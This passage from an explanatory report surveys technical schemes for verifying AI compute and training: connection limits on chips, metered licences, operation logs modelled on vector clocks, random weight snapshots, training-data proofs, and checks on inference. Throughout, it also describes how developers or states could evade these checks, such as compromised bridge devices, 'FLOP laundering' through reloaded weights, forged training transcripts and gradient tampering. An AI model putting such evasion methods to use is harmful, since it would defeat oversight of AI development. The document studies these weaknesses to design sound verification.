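For rival states, Petrie and Aarne would prefer a key service that several countries maintain together. They think the easiest way to get one is for each party that monitors the manufacturing to publish its own table, so that third parties can compare them. A false entry in one country's table would stand out unless the other countries had agreed to include it. The comparison makes the keys more trustworthy but does not reveal how many members a cluster has. A group of states that wanted to cap cluster size would still need the external version, perhaps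 with the shared signatures that *Keep the Future Human* proposes.

Petrie and Aarne point out that the external version would also reduce public-key work, because it routes approval through a central service. That work may become significant if every chip in a very large cluster exchanges data directly with every other.

### What the encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne estimate what share of an H100's arithmetic capacity encryption would use. AES-256 applies 14 rounds of about four operations to each byte, which they round to 50 operations. Authentication, which lets the recipient detect altered data, adds about 25 more, for a total of about 75 per byte. They divide the operations required by the H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second.

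| Traffic to encrypt | Bytes per second | Operations per second for encryption | Share of the H100's peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, to nearby chips | 900 × 10^9 | 6.75 × 10^13 | 3.4% |
| The chip's own memory | 3,000 × 10^9 | 2.25 × 10^14 | 11.4% |
| PCIe, to everything else | 128 × 10^9 | 9.6 × 10^12 | 0.5% |

Redoing the arithmetic confirms their rounded results of 3, 11 and 0.5 percent, but their printed formula for PCIe mistakenly uses the memory bandwidth of 3,000 billion bytes per second, which would give 11 percent again. The correct result of 0.5 percent comes from the PCIe bandwidth of 128 billion bytes per second, which they give elsewhere. With the memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second in NVIDIA's datasheet, the figure for memory would be 12.7 percent.

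These are order-of-magnitude estimates. They treat an encryption step as equal to a multiplication of 8-bit numbers, although a chip would probably use separate circuits for encryption, and Petrie and Aarne expect dedicated hardware to do better. The percentages also don't include delay. A chip can do most of the AES work before the data arrives, so encryption need not slow the traffic much, but the H100's existing encryption of PCIe traffic does add some delay.

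Limiting which chips can connect requires encrypting only the data that leaves the tamper-protected enclosure. Memory traffic stays inside the chip's package, so it does not need encryption. The overhead therefore depends on the size of the enclosure. If each accelerator has its own enclosure, NVLink traffic must be encrypted, which adds about 3 percent. If one enclosure holds a whole rack, NVLink traffic stays inside and the overhead falls to roughly the PCIe figure. But the more chips an enclosure contains, the more likely one is to fail where the owner cannot reach it.

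Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept an extra cost of 1 or 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulations demanded it, and 20 percent with high-level support. NVLink encryption would therefore probably need a legal requirement or a commercial reason. O'Gara and colleagues point to confidential computing, which keeps customers' data and models secret while chips work on them, as such a reason. Extending it across many chips probably requires encrypted links, so chip makers may add the hardware even without a legal requirement. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, NVIDIA had suggested that its Blackwell chips might encrypt NVLink traffic but had published no details.

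Without full encryption, chips could challenge each other to prove their identity at random moments. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to be less secure.

### Ways around a connection limit

O'Gara and colleagues describe a bridge in which a few compromised devices pass averaged gradients between separate groups of chips. This could take very little tampering. If a developer's 10,000 chips sit in ten groups, one compromised device in each group might be enough, whereas falsifying the operation counts would require tampering with a large share of the chips.

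This is a problem for designs that rely on inspectors finding signs of tampering. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper-evident enclosures sufficient for verification because an owner could not secretly open a large number of them, but a bridge requires opening only a few. If inspectors examine 500 of the 10,000 devices at random, they are almost certain to find at least one of 1,000 opened devices, but have only a 40 percent chance of finding any of ten.

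Petrie and Aarne also describe enclosures that permanently disable the accelerator when someone breaks in, which would prevent the bridge rather than just record it. They think state attackers could probably defeat the best existing enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. That cost matters less to an attacker who has to defeat only ten devices.

If a limit covers only the direct links between accelerators, a chip can still send data over PCIe to the host, the server's main processor, which passes it to other chips. O'Gara and colleagues expect this route to slow training, and suggest increasing the delay on PCIe to discourage it further. The added delay could also slow ordinary work, since PCIe carries the chip's traffic with the rest of the data center. FlexHEG's interlock deals with this route more directly, because data sent to the host must also pass through the interlock.

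An interlock in the network card would be easier to add to existing machines, and Petrie and Aarne consider it a promising option. But NVLink traffic does not pass through the network card, so the interlock could limit only how many servers or racks work together. Someone else would have to verify how many chips each one contains. The largest cloud companies also have their own network protocols and security hardware. Petrie and Aarne think the companies could replace these, though at some expense.

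### Limits outside the chip

Ansari rates connection limits built into chips as speculative, the lowest of his four feasibility grades, meaning that they have no clear path to implementation. He rates limits on cluster size in external infrastructure as near-term, meaning that they need engineering effort but no fundamental research. He based the grades on published work, without testing any hardware, and took the more cautious view where his sources disagreed.

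Even a finished chip design would take years to have an effect, because older chips without a connection limit could still work together. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add FlexHEG hardware to all leading accelerator designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation is no longer useful for frontier work, for a total of about four to eight years.

Al Ramiah and colleagues likewise expect modest near-term benefits, mainly from infrastructure limits that governments could introduce quickly. They doubt that either kind of limit will stay useful for long, because distributed training is improving and regulators would struggle to detect that a developer has split up a task.

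*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) moves the checkpoint from the accelerators to the uplink, the connection between a data center's clusters and the outside world. This is meant to let an operator prove to an auditor that a cluster ran no undeclared work. The paper also cites earlier work by Scher and Thiergart on external networking equipment that enforces bandwidth limits.

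Equipment at the uplink works with any chip, including those already installed, and needs no keys inside the accelerators. It also applies the limit to the whole cluster, so at one gigabyte per second the Llama 3 exchange would take 27 minutes instead of 1.6 seconds. But it cannot limit how many chips work together behind the uplink, so inspectors have to count the chips and make sure no second cable leaves the building.

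## Designs that count computation across many chips

A connection limit restricts how many chips work together at one time, but not how much they compute over the following months. A rule about training compute therefore needs a running total across chips and months. A regulator can keep a rough total in its own records by issuing permission to compute in instalments.

### Metered licences

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) works out a minimal version of the licensing scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, which could be delivered by a firmware update. In its example, one licence allows a chip 10^15 clock cycles, which would last an H100 a little over six days at its peak speed of about 1.8 billion cycles per second.

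The regulator's record of issued licences works as a ledger. Owners would find it harder to omit a chip from this ledger than from a set of meter reports, because a concealed chip stops within days unless the owner has saved up licences. Petrie suggests that regulators could demand attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

The developer from the earlier example, with 10,000 chips running for 90 days, would need 15 of these licences per chip, or 150,000 in all. Together, the licences would permit about 8 × 10^25 operations, which is what the chips could perform at peak speed. The chips performed 3.1 × 10^25, because they ran at 40 percent of their peak. The ledger therefore gives a valid upper bound on the developer's total, though a looser one than meter readings would. The ledger would have the same entries whether the developer trained one model or ten.

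A licence does not identify a model. Petrie wanted to switch chips on or off, not control their use in detail, and chose to meter clock cycles partly because they are close to a measure of time. A regulator could ask applicants what their work is for, but would have to rely on their answers. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities a chip could meter, including energy, memory traffic and traffic to other chips. Heavy traffic between chips would suggest that they share a large job, but would not identify the job.

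The chip also has to record which licences it has used, in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie suggests microscopic fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, and guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses one fuse, 100 fuses cover less than two years of six-day licences. To make them last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days. Al Ramiah and colleagues want licensing to work as a pause button, but with 18-day licences a chip could keep computing for up to 18 days after the regulator stopped issuing them.

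### A log that travels with the data

To connect operations with a model, the count has to follow the data from chip to chip. Petrie and Aarne sketch a way to do this with FlexHEG's interlock. They assume that each interlock can already count its own accelerator's operations, using the chip's counters, the programs it runs or its power consumption. The interlocks then combine their counts in four steps:

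1. The operator turns each accelerator off, long enough to erase its memory, and back on.
2. The interlock creates a new session ID for itself and sets the operation count for that ID to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock puts its entire log in front of the data. The log lists every source it has information about, with an operation count for each.
4. The receiving interlock reads the log, adds any sources that are new to it, and replaces its own count for a source if the incoming count is higher.

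Without the power cycle in step 1, an accelerator could start with a count of zero while its memory still held results from an earlier run. If the accelerator kept its old session ID when its count restarted, other interlocks would still hold the old, higher count, and step 4 would ignore the new work until the new count exceeded the old one.

The earlier double-counting example, with the two chips now called A and B, shows why the log needs a separate entry for each source.

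| Event | With one running total | With a log for each source |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A has 2,000 | A has A: 2,000 |
| B receives A's result and performs 1,000 | B has 3,000 | B has A: 2,000 and B: 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A has A: 2,000 and B: 1,000, which add up to 3,000 |

The error in the running total grows with each transfer. If A and B keep passing results back and forth without doing more work, the total becomes 8,000, then 13,000, and reaches 233,000 after ten transfers. Taking the higher of the two running totals instead of adding them can undercount. If A and B each perform 2,000 operations separately and then exchange results, the higher total is 2,000, but the true total is 4,000.

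Computer scientists solved a similar problem in ordering events on computers that share no clock. Leslie Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) gives each computer a counter that it includes in its messages. A computer that receives a message moves its own counter past the number in the message. An event that could have influenced another always gets the lower number, but a lower number does not mean that an event could have influenced the other. In the late 1980s, Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern independently replaced the single number with a list of counters, one for each computer. A computer that receives a message compares the list in it with its own and keeps the higher value for each entry. Each entry then gives the number of events on that computer that could have influenced the recipient's current state.

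Petrie and Aarne's log is in effect one of these lists, now called vector clocks, except that it counts operations instead of events. Programmers who use vector clocks normally want an accurate count, but an AI developer may want a false one, so the log also needs FlexHEG's tamper protection and encrypted links.

The log can distinguish cases that produce identical meter readings. If 10,000 chips trained one model together, the log attached to the weights would list 10,000 sources and total 3.1 × 10^25 operations. If the same chips were split into ten groups that each trained a separate model, each model's log would list 1,000 sources and total 3.1 × 10^24 operations. A developer who trained the ten models one after another would have to power-cycle the chips between runs, or each model's log would also include the operations from earlier runs.

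This design counts all operations that could have influenced a result, whether or not they did. If one chip in each of the ten groups exchanged a few bytes with the next group, the logs would merge, and each model's count could become the total for all ten. An honest developer would have to keep its runs strictly apart to get low counts. A regulator may accept this error because it makes totals too high rather than too low, but developers could dispute the resulting false alarms only by showing what the exchanged data contained.

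### What the log costs

Petrie and Aarne estimate that the log would be about 30 megabytes for a million sources. Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session ID, 12 for the operation count and one bit for the type of source. They consider this small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically send each other. But the interlock adds the log to every transfer, so its relative overhead depends on message size. The table uses 28 bytes per source.

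| Sources in the log | Size of the log | Message size at which the log adds 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28 kilobytes | 2.8 megabytes |
| 16,000 | 448 kilobytes | 45 megabytes |
| 100,000 | 2.8 megabytes | 280 megabytes |
| 1,000,000 | 28 megabytes | 2.8 gigabytes |

Tensor parallelism uses much smaller messages than those in the last row. Llama 3's largest version represents each token, a word or part of a word, by 16,384 numbers. If each number takes two bytes and eight chips divide the numbers for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, each chip's share is about 34 megabytes. A log of 16,000 sources would add 1.3 percent to a message of that size. A log of a million would add more than 80 percent, and the interlock would have to compare a million entries for each message it received.

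There can also be more sources than chips, because every power cycle creates a new source. If Meta had power-cycled all 16,000 chips after each of the 466 interruptions in its Llama 3 run, and resumed each time from a checkpoint with its log attached, the log would have grown to about 7.5 million entries, or 210 megabytes.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could summarise groups of chips. With one entry per 72-chip rack, a million chips would need only about 14,000 entries, or 390 kilobytes. A single device would have to count for the whole rack. Otherwise, one message might count 5 operations by chip X and 3 by chip Y, while another counts 3 by X and 5 by Y. Both totals are 8, so the recipient would keep 8, although the rack has done 10.

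The interlock sends the log before the data, so during a long transfer the accelerator could do more work that affects the rest of the message but isn't in the log. Petrie and Aarne would therefore add a margin to the count in advance and stop the transfer if the accelerator exceeds it. The interlock would hold back incoming data until the transfer had finished. The margin does not build up over time, since recipients keep the highest count for each source instead of adding the counts together. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a ten-millisecond transfer needs a margin of 4 × 10^12 operations, about a billionth of what the chip does in 90 days.

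### Logging every operation

Petrie and Aarne also describe a fuller record, called a compute graph, that lists in order each mathematical operation on a block of data and each transfer between chips. Developers declare the operations in advance or as the chips perform them, and the guarantee processor can check the declarations by repeating a random part of the work.

This record grows with the time the chips run. Petrie and Aarne assume that an accelerator runs about 10 kernels per second and that each takes 1 kilobyte to describe. A single chip then produces 10 kilobytes per second, or 78 gigabytes in 90 days, which fits on an ordinary drive. But 100,000 chips produce 1 gigabyte per second, or about 7.8 petabytes in 90 days. A million chips produce 10 gigabytes per second, which Petrie and Aarne say is faster than a solid-state drive can write. The operation log for 100,000 chips stays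 at 2.8 megabytes however long they run, unless someone restarts them.

A checker with the full graph could trace which operations fed into the final weights, and so leave out the work of a chip that only exchanged a few irrelevant bytes with the training run. It could also look for particular kinds of work, such as training on a model's own attempts at problems. Both require joining the pieces of the graph from all the chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the FlexHEG devices could divide this analysis among themselves, for example each time the developer saves the weights, and pass on short summaries. The travelling log is already such a summary for operation totals.

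### Results that return as outside data

Training data, users' questions and saved weights all enter the cluster from outside. A developer who resumes from a checkpoint can attach a signed certificate containing its log, so that the count continues where it stopped. Overlapping session IDs also let interlocks combine several saved results without counting shared work twice. A dishonest developer could discard the certificate, restart the chips and load the same weights as if they were training data, which would reset the count to zero. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering" and suggest audits and delays as defences.

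For audits, the interlock computes a hash of the incoming data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, and logs the hash and the amount of data. An auditor inspects the data separately and certifies the hash, perhaps after checking that people wrote a random sample of the data. The system could allow small amounts of unexplained data if it kept a running total.

Sampling would probably catch a crude attempt to hide model weights in training text. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 60 terabytes of text at four bytes per token. If a developer hid Llama 3's 810 gigabytes of weights in that text, the weights would make up about 1.3 percent of the total, and 340 random samples would have a 99 percent chance of including some of them, though the auditor would still have to recognise them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*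 warns that there is no limit on what someone could hide in users' questions to a model, because people can write anything.

The same paper proposes hashing all traffic where it enters and leaves the data center. The operator keeps the original data, and an auditor can later pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a separate facility for checking. The paper calculates that if 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. It does not settle how the facility would repeat the computations exactly.

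Audited hashes are inconvenient for honest developers. Computers outside the accelerators usually convert text into tokens, which changes the hash. The auditor would therefore have to inspect the data exactly as it enters the interlock, or also verify the conversion.

Requiring a delay before outside data can be used takes less inspection. The developer has to prove that the data existed some months earlier, either through an auditor who saw its hash then or a public blockchain that recorded the hash. Petrie and Aarne give an example in which FlexHEG stops any workload at 10^26 operations and requires outside data to be at least three months old. They write that a developer would need ten restarts, and at least 30 months, to reach 10^27 operations. But ten segments of 10^26 operations have only nine gaps between them, so the waiting takes 27 months.

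The computing time adds to that delay. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, 100,000 chips complete a segment in 29 days and ten segments in about nine and a half months. With the delay, the run would take about 36 months, nearly four times as long. But the developer could keep the chips busy during the waits by training four models in rotation, and finish all four soon after the 36 months, so the delay would slow each model without reducing the total amount of training.

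It would also keep out fresh data. A developer could not train on last month's news without an audit, and a chatbot would be unusable if questions took three months to reach it. Petrie and Aarne think that a few seconds of delay might be enough to prevent separate clusters from working on one model at the same time, and that the interlock could add this delay if it had enough memory. At 100 gigabytes per second, the speed of the newest network cards, three seconds of data would take up 300 gigabytes, almost four times the memory of an H100. Training text normally arrives far more slowly, so the interlock might need much less memory. How well the delay works depends on how often a training method has to exchange results between clusters.

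### Work the log does not count

The log does not record operations on chips without an interlock. If 3,000 protected chips train a model alongside 7,000 unprotected ones, the log records the unprotected chips' corrections as outside data, with a hash and a size but no operation count. A full set of corrections for a model of Llama 3's size takes up 810 gigabytes, so repeated exchanges would quickly exceed any small allowance for unexplained data. A regulator would then have reason to investigate, but could not tell from the log how many operations were missing. If the developer trains the model entirely on unprotected chips, there is no log.

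The log also leaves out work that ends without a message, such as failed attempts at generating training examples. If a chip fails 99 times and then sends a successful example, its count includes all 100 attempts. But if 1,000 chips search separately and only ten find something worth sending, the log contains only the work of those ten, even though the developer would have found fewer good examples without the other 990.

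People can also carry results between chips. A developer might train ten small versions of a model, read the results on a screen and use the best one's settings for the main run. Data from the test chips reaches the main run only through the engineer who types in the settings. Legal rules would have to settle whether such tests count toward a model's total, but the log could not include them even if the rules required it.

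Distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one, is harder to handle. Ansari lists it among the techniques that let developers get around compute thresholds. If the existing model runs on FlexHEG devices and certificates accompany its weights and outputs, the log counts the work behind it. But outputs from another company's model arrive as ordinary text. A billion tokens take up about 4 gigabytes, 0.5 percent of the size of Llama 3's weights, so an allowance small enough to block a checkpoint could still let in a billion tokens of another model's answers. An auditor would then have to recognise that a machine wrote them.

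### What engineers have built

In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip metering as still needing research, citing Barnett and colleagues, who had found no functional prototypes of on-chip governance mechanisms. A design by Petrie would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each controlling some essential circuit and counting down its own allowance. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but no single enclosure would protect them all. FlexHEG's guarantee processor is easier to enclose, but Ansari notes that it would be a single point of failure.

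Counting operations is much easier when the owner cooperates. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a way to estimate what share of their peak speed a company's NVIDIA chips are using, without changing the programs that run on them. The method combines the chip's clock speed with an existing counter that records how much of the time the matrix circuits are active. Its developers tested it in controlled experiments and on production workloads. The estimated share does not depend on the number format, so converting it to a number of operations requires knowing which format the chip used. The method is meant for operators looking for wasted capacity, who have no reason to falsify the counters.

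FlexHEG is at the early prototype stage. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) reported that work had begun on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts, costing less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all of their security requirements. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne could refer to an existing prototype that measures power at high resolution from outside the chip. These measurements are hard to falsify without modifying the hardware, but they give only an approximate count of operations, for one device at a time.

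Licensing may need less new hardware. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware-only proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six months. He thought licensing was probably easier than the restrictions NVIDIA had already put on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, which required its chips to tell mining apart from other work. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the H100 has the secure boot and the protection against reinstalling old firmware that his scheme needs, but he could not determine how much secure memory was left for recording used licences.

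Petrie and Aarne only sketch the multi-chip log, and they list a reliable compute graph among projects for future work. The hashing device for a data center's outside traffic is also only a design. Its inventors expect a demonstration model to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a comparatively small amount for parts.

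## Tests for which model a cluster trained or ran

Some rules concern a particular model rather than an amount of computation. The operation log that Petrie and Aarne propose would show how much computation went into a set of weights, but not the data or methods used to produce them.

### Why a hash of one chip's weights is not enough

Anyone who holds a complete file of weights can identify it by its hash. In a cluster, each chip holds only part of the file, called a shard, so it can hash that shard but not the whole model.

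The hash of a shard depends on how engineers divided the model. If they cut a matrix into eight blocks for eight chips on Monday and into 16 smaller blocks for 16 chips on Tuesday, none of Tuesday's hashes will match any of Monday's, even though the weights are the same. Hashes can also match when the model has changed. If a developer retrains only the last few layers, the chips that hold the other layers report the same hashes as before.

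A verifier checking a whole model needs the layout (which block of which matrix each chip holds) and all the shards from the same moment, because training changes the weights at every update. Normally only the operator has these. Even a hash of the complete model shows only whether the weights match a file already on record. A newly trained model matches no such file, so the verifier has to find out how the developer produced it.

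### Snapshots and training transcripts

A single shard can still be useful evidence if its owner has to explain where it came from. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, built a monitoring scheme on this idea:

1. At random moments, each chip's firmware briefly halts the work and copies the weights in the chip's memory to the owner's storage. It keeps a hash of the copy where the owner cannot change it, or signs the hash and sends it to a trusted server.
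2. The developer keeps a training transcript of every run. The transcript contains the training data in order, the settings and random seed, and the checkpoints.
3. An inspector picks chips at random from a list of the owner's chips, checks their serial numbers, reads the hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the owner supplies the matching shard and the transcript of the run that produced it.
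5. A verifier checks that the transcript really leads to that shard, and then checks whether the run followed the rules.

The moments have to be random, because an owner who could predict them would load harmless weights just in time. It is hard to invent a false training run that accounts for a shard, because a shard contains millions or billions of numbers that follow almost entirely from the run's data and settings. Shavit notes that even if each number were rounded to a single bit, there would be far more than 2^1,000,000 possible shards. The transcript supplies the rest of the model, including its layout, which the chip's hash does not include.

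Developers would not want to show their data and weights to an inspector. They could hand over only hashes of the transcript at first, and later load the originals into a small offline cluster that both sides trust. The firmware also has to find the weights, since different programs store them in different parts of a chip's memory. Shavit suggests logging the program along with the memory and locating the weights afterwards.

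Transcripts could also stop a developer from presenting one long run as many short ones, each starting from the last one's checkpoint. Shavit would require every run to start from weights that a public random number generator produces from a short seed, so that a verifier can reproduce them. Strictly applied, this rule would also forbid fine-tuning, in which a developer continues to train a finished model. The rule would therefore have to allow a run to start from a trained model if the developer attaches the transcript of the earlier run.

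Shavit described the problem of checking transcripts but did not solve it. A developer hiding a forbidden run might spend more computation on a forged transcript than on the run itself. Two years later, Scher and Thiergart rated weight logging on chips as moderately feasible and one to five years away, though they thought it was probably worth trying on existing chips.

### How many chips to inspect

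Suppose an owner has 100,000 listed chips and 1,000 of them did undeclared work. A randomly chosen chip has a 99 percent chance of not being one of the 1,000, so the chance that k random chips include none of them is 0.99^k. This falls below 5 percent at k = 299, so inspecting about 300 chips gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The number of inspections needed depends on the share of chips that did undeclared work and hardly at all on the length of the list. If only 100 chips did undeclared work, the inspector would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

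This calculation assumes that every chip used in the forbidden run holds a snapshot from it. In Shavit's example, each chip takes snapshots at random times, once every ten days on average, so a chip used in the run for d days holds at least one snapshot from it with probability 1 − e^(−d/10). The table shows how this changes the sample.

| Days each of the 1,000 chips spent on the run | Chance that a chip has a snapshot from it | Chips to inspect for 95 percent detection |
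|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95% | 315 |
| 10 | 63% | 475 |
| 3 | 26% | 1,150 |
| 1 | 10% | 3,150 |

A developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors return every month. Shavit puts the gain at less than 5 percent.

He also calculated that, for an owner of 100,000 H100s and a threshold of about 10^25 operations, inspectors would have to examine 771 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a violation within 30 days. If the threshold were set at the scale of GPT-3, about 3 × 10^23 operations, they would have to examine 24,300 a year, almost a quarter of the owner's chips. Snapshots taken before a run crosses the threshold do not show a violation, so the 90 percent chance applies only to runs that reach twice the threshold.

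Shavit estimated that covering the whole world would take 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. At 1,000 chips per inspector, this would require 232 inspectors; the International Atomic Energy Agency had about 280 in 2021. Epoch AI already counts 20.2 million frontier chips, which would require about 470 inspectors if his other assumptions held.

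Sampling fails if the list of chips is incomplete. If the 1,000 chips used in the violation are not on it, an inspector can examine all 100,000 listed chips and find no violation. Exempting chips has the same effect. Shavit concedes that some would have to be exempt until someone can reliably tell AI training from work such as climate modelling, so his guarantee covers only the chips that owners agree to have monitored.

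This test also fails if inspectors cannot tie a snapshot to a run. A shard does not show how large its run was, so owners would have to keep transcripts of even small runs, including checkpoints that can each take up terabytes. Shavit treats a refusal to explain a snapshot as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit, but honest owners also lose files. An inspection of 300 chips would collect about 900 snapshots from the past month. If honest owners had lost the records for 1 percent of their snapshots, about nine would have no explanation. The three guilty chips expected in the sample would add about nine more, and the inspector would have to investigate them all before accusing anyone.

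### Proving what data trained a model

Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud later worked on the transcript problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They asked how a developer could prove which data produced a set of weights without the verifier repeating the whole run.

The main test relies on a model's brief memorization of its recent training data. Training on a passage lowers the model's error on that passage more than on similar text it has never seen, and the difference then fades. For each checkpoint, the verifier samples the data that the developer claims to have used just before it, and compares the model's error on that sample with its error on unseen text. If the claim is true, the difference should peak at that checkpoint.

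Choi and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 times. They also used published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and found that the effect was clearer in larger models. They then tried several ways of faking a transcript.

| False transcript | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The start of one run joined to the end of another | The weights jump at the join, and the model shows no memory of data from before it |
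| Invented checkpoints that smooth out the jump | The invented checkpoints show no memory of the data claimed for them |
| Some declared data never used | Too many of the declared examples show no drop in error |
| Extra data that the developer did not declare | The memory test finds nothing, but the weights move unusually far, and rerunning that part of the training gives different weights |

With a 1 percent sample of the data, the new tests would take about 1.3 percent as much computation as the training, not counting any reruns.

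A developer might also look for a second, harmless dataset that produces the same weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset, and the seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of the dataset changes the order completely, so a developer cannot adjust the data to steer training towards weights it already has.

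The tests do not catch a modest amount of extra data confined to a few stretches of the run, or small changes to the weights that might plant a hidden behaviour. They also do not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because that data does not yet exist when the developer has to fix the seed. A verifier could therefore check the early training on text but not later reinforcement learning. The experiments were also small. Llama 3's largest version has over 3,000 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model and trained on about 1,700 times as many tokens.

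### Rerunning parts of a training run

A verifier who reruns part of a training run rarely gets exactly the same numbers. Chips round every result, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. That order varies with the hardware and software. The verifier must either accept small differences, which a cheater can exploit, or find a way to remove them.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking fine-tuning that a company hires an outside provider to do. The provider records the model's weights at intervals and publishes hashes that it cannot change later. A committee then reruns randomly chosen intervals and checks that the gradients match within a tolerance, which is based on how much honest reruns differ across various chips. In tests on ten GPUs with language, image and diffusion models, at most 1.1 percent of honest work failed the check,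 and the average was far lower. The system caught every attack tested and added 14.3 percent to the computation.

Su and colleagues also designed an attacker who knew the rules and altered the gradients as much as the tolerance allowed. The attack beat the memory test of Choi and colleagues in at least one setting, and the original proof-of-learning method that Shavit's transcripts are based on, but it did not beat OVIG. Because they designed both the attack and the defence, stronger attacks may exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still lists detecting code and data designed to fool partial reruns as an open problem.

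*Verde* (2025) removes the rounding differences with a library of operations that give identical results on different hardware. Two or more providers run the same training job, and if their results differ, a referee narrows the dispute to one training step and then to one operation. This takes at least twice the original computation but less than ten times as much. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the customer of a proprietary model reruns blocks of the fine-tuning in secure hardware and compares the results with hashes that the provider recorded.

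*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that calculates a short fingerprint of a model's weights before and after each training step, adds it to a signed chain, and reruns some steps at random. In tests on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the method added up to 19 percent to training time and 11 percent to memory use at the largest size. The added time is close to the 20 percent overhead that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would accept only with high-level support.

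The signature comes from a program on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma disguised the program's code to keep the trainer from copying or altering it, and they call it an engineering assumption that this works. The protection may be enough for their purpose of making published research easier to trust, but a state trying to conceal a training run would have strong reasons to break the program.

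All four systems start from a declared job. They can show that a provider carried it out as described, but not that the rest of the cluster was idle or that nobody used the same chips for another model afterwards.

### Checking the model that answers questions

Checking which model produced an answer is easier than checking how a model was trained, because a verifier who has the weights can repeat a single answer with little compute. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider uses a known random seed to pick each token. The verifier runs the same question and answer through a trusted copy of the model and measures how far the provider's choices differ from the copy's. Normally, more than 98 percent of tokens match exactly.

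Researchers tested three models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters, comparing the correct setup with slightly wrong ones. One wrong setup compressed the weights to four bits per number, which saves the provider money. With 300 tokens, the test distinguished this version from the original with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. If the provider also sends a short summary of the model's internal activity, two tokens are enough. A different model should be easier to detect than these altered versions of the right one.

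Differences in hardware make the test less sensitive. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed for several types of GPU at once, their standard method could not detect two of the smallest changes to the 30-billion-parameter model. They also set their threshold so that 1 percent of honest batches would fail. At that rate, a verifier checking 10,000 honest batches a day would get about 100 false alarms.

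Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, aims for an exact match instead. He found that most inference software gives identical results every time if the verifier knows the chip type, the weights, the software versions, how many questions the chips processed together, and how the operator divided the model. He also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four NVIDIA chip types on an ordinary processor. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the program matched all 71 million intermediate numbers he compared in one attention block, a main component of such models.

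Splitting individual matrices over a different number of chips also changed the rounding and slightly altered the results, so a verifier could catch an operator who misreported that number. Placing successive layers on different chips did not change the results, so a verifier cannot use them to work out the total number of chips.

Cankaya estimates that a verifier would need about three server processors to check 3,200 answers a day from a model with 100 billion active parameters, and up to 275 to check a larger sample with much longer texts. Simulating the rounding would take at least ten times as many processors, or about 30 to 2,750. That is little computing compared with the work under inspection. He did not cover training, in which some operations add numbers in an unpredictable order.

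Both methods require the verifier to have the weights. With *IMMACULATE* (2026), the owner of a secret model can instead publish a cryptographic commitment to its weights, then prove, for selected questions, that the answers stayed close to what those weights would have produced. Such proofs are slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

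### Work that nobody declared

A cluster could pass all of these tests and still train a forbidden model on its spare capacity. Ruling that out requires the declared jobs to add up to the data center's full capacity, as in the register of chip activity that Scher and Thiergart suggest. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this compute accounting.

Measuring electric current could help find undeclared work. Kimpson (2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*) recorded a GPU's current for 23.4 hours as it idled, trained models and answered questions. A program that had learned the pattern of permitted work (idling and answering questions) flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows in which the GPU was training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 periods in which training alternated with permitted work,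 typically within three seconds.

A program that monitors a chip's electrical current raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, though a single alarm is a weak basis for an estimate. A more serious problem is that the operator supplies the examples of permitted work. If the operator trains a model while recording those examples, the program can miss later training. The current shows what kind of work a chip is doing but not which model it is working on.

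### When a changed model counts as a new one

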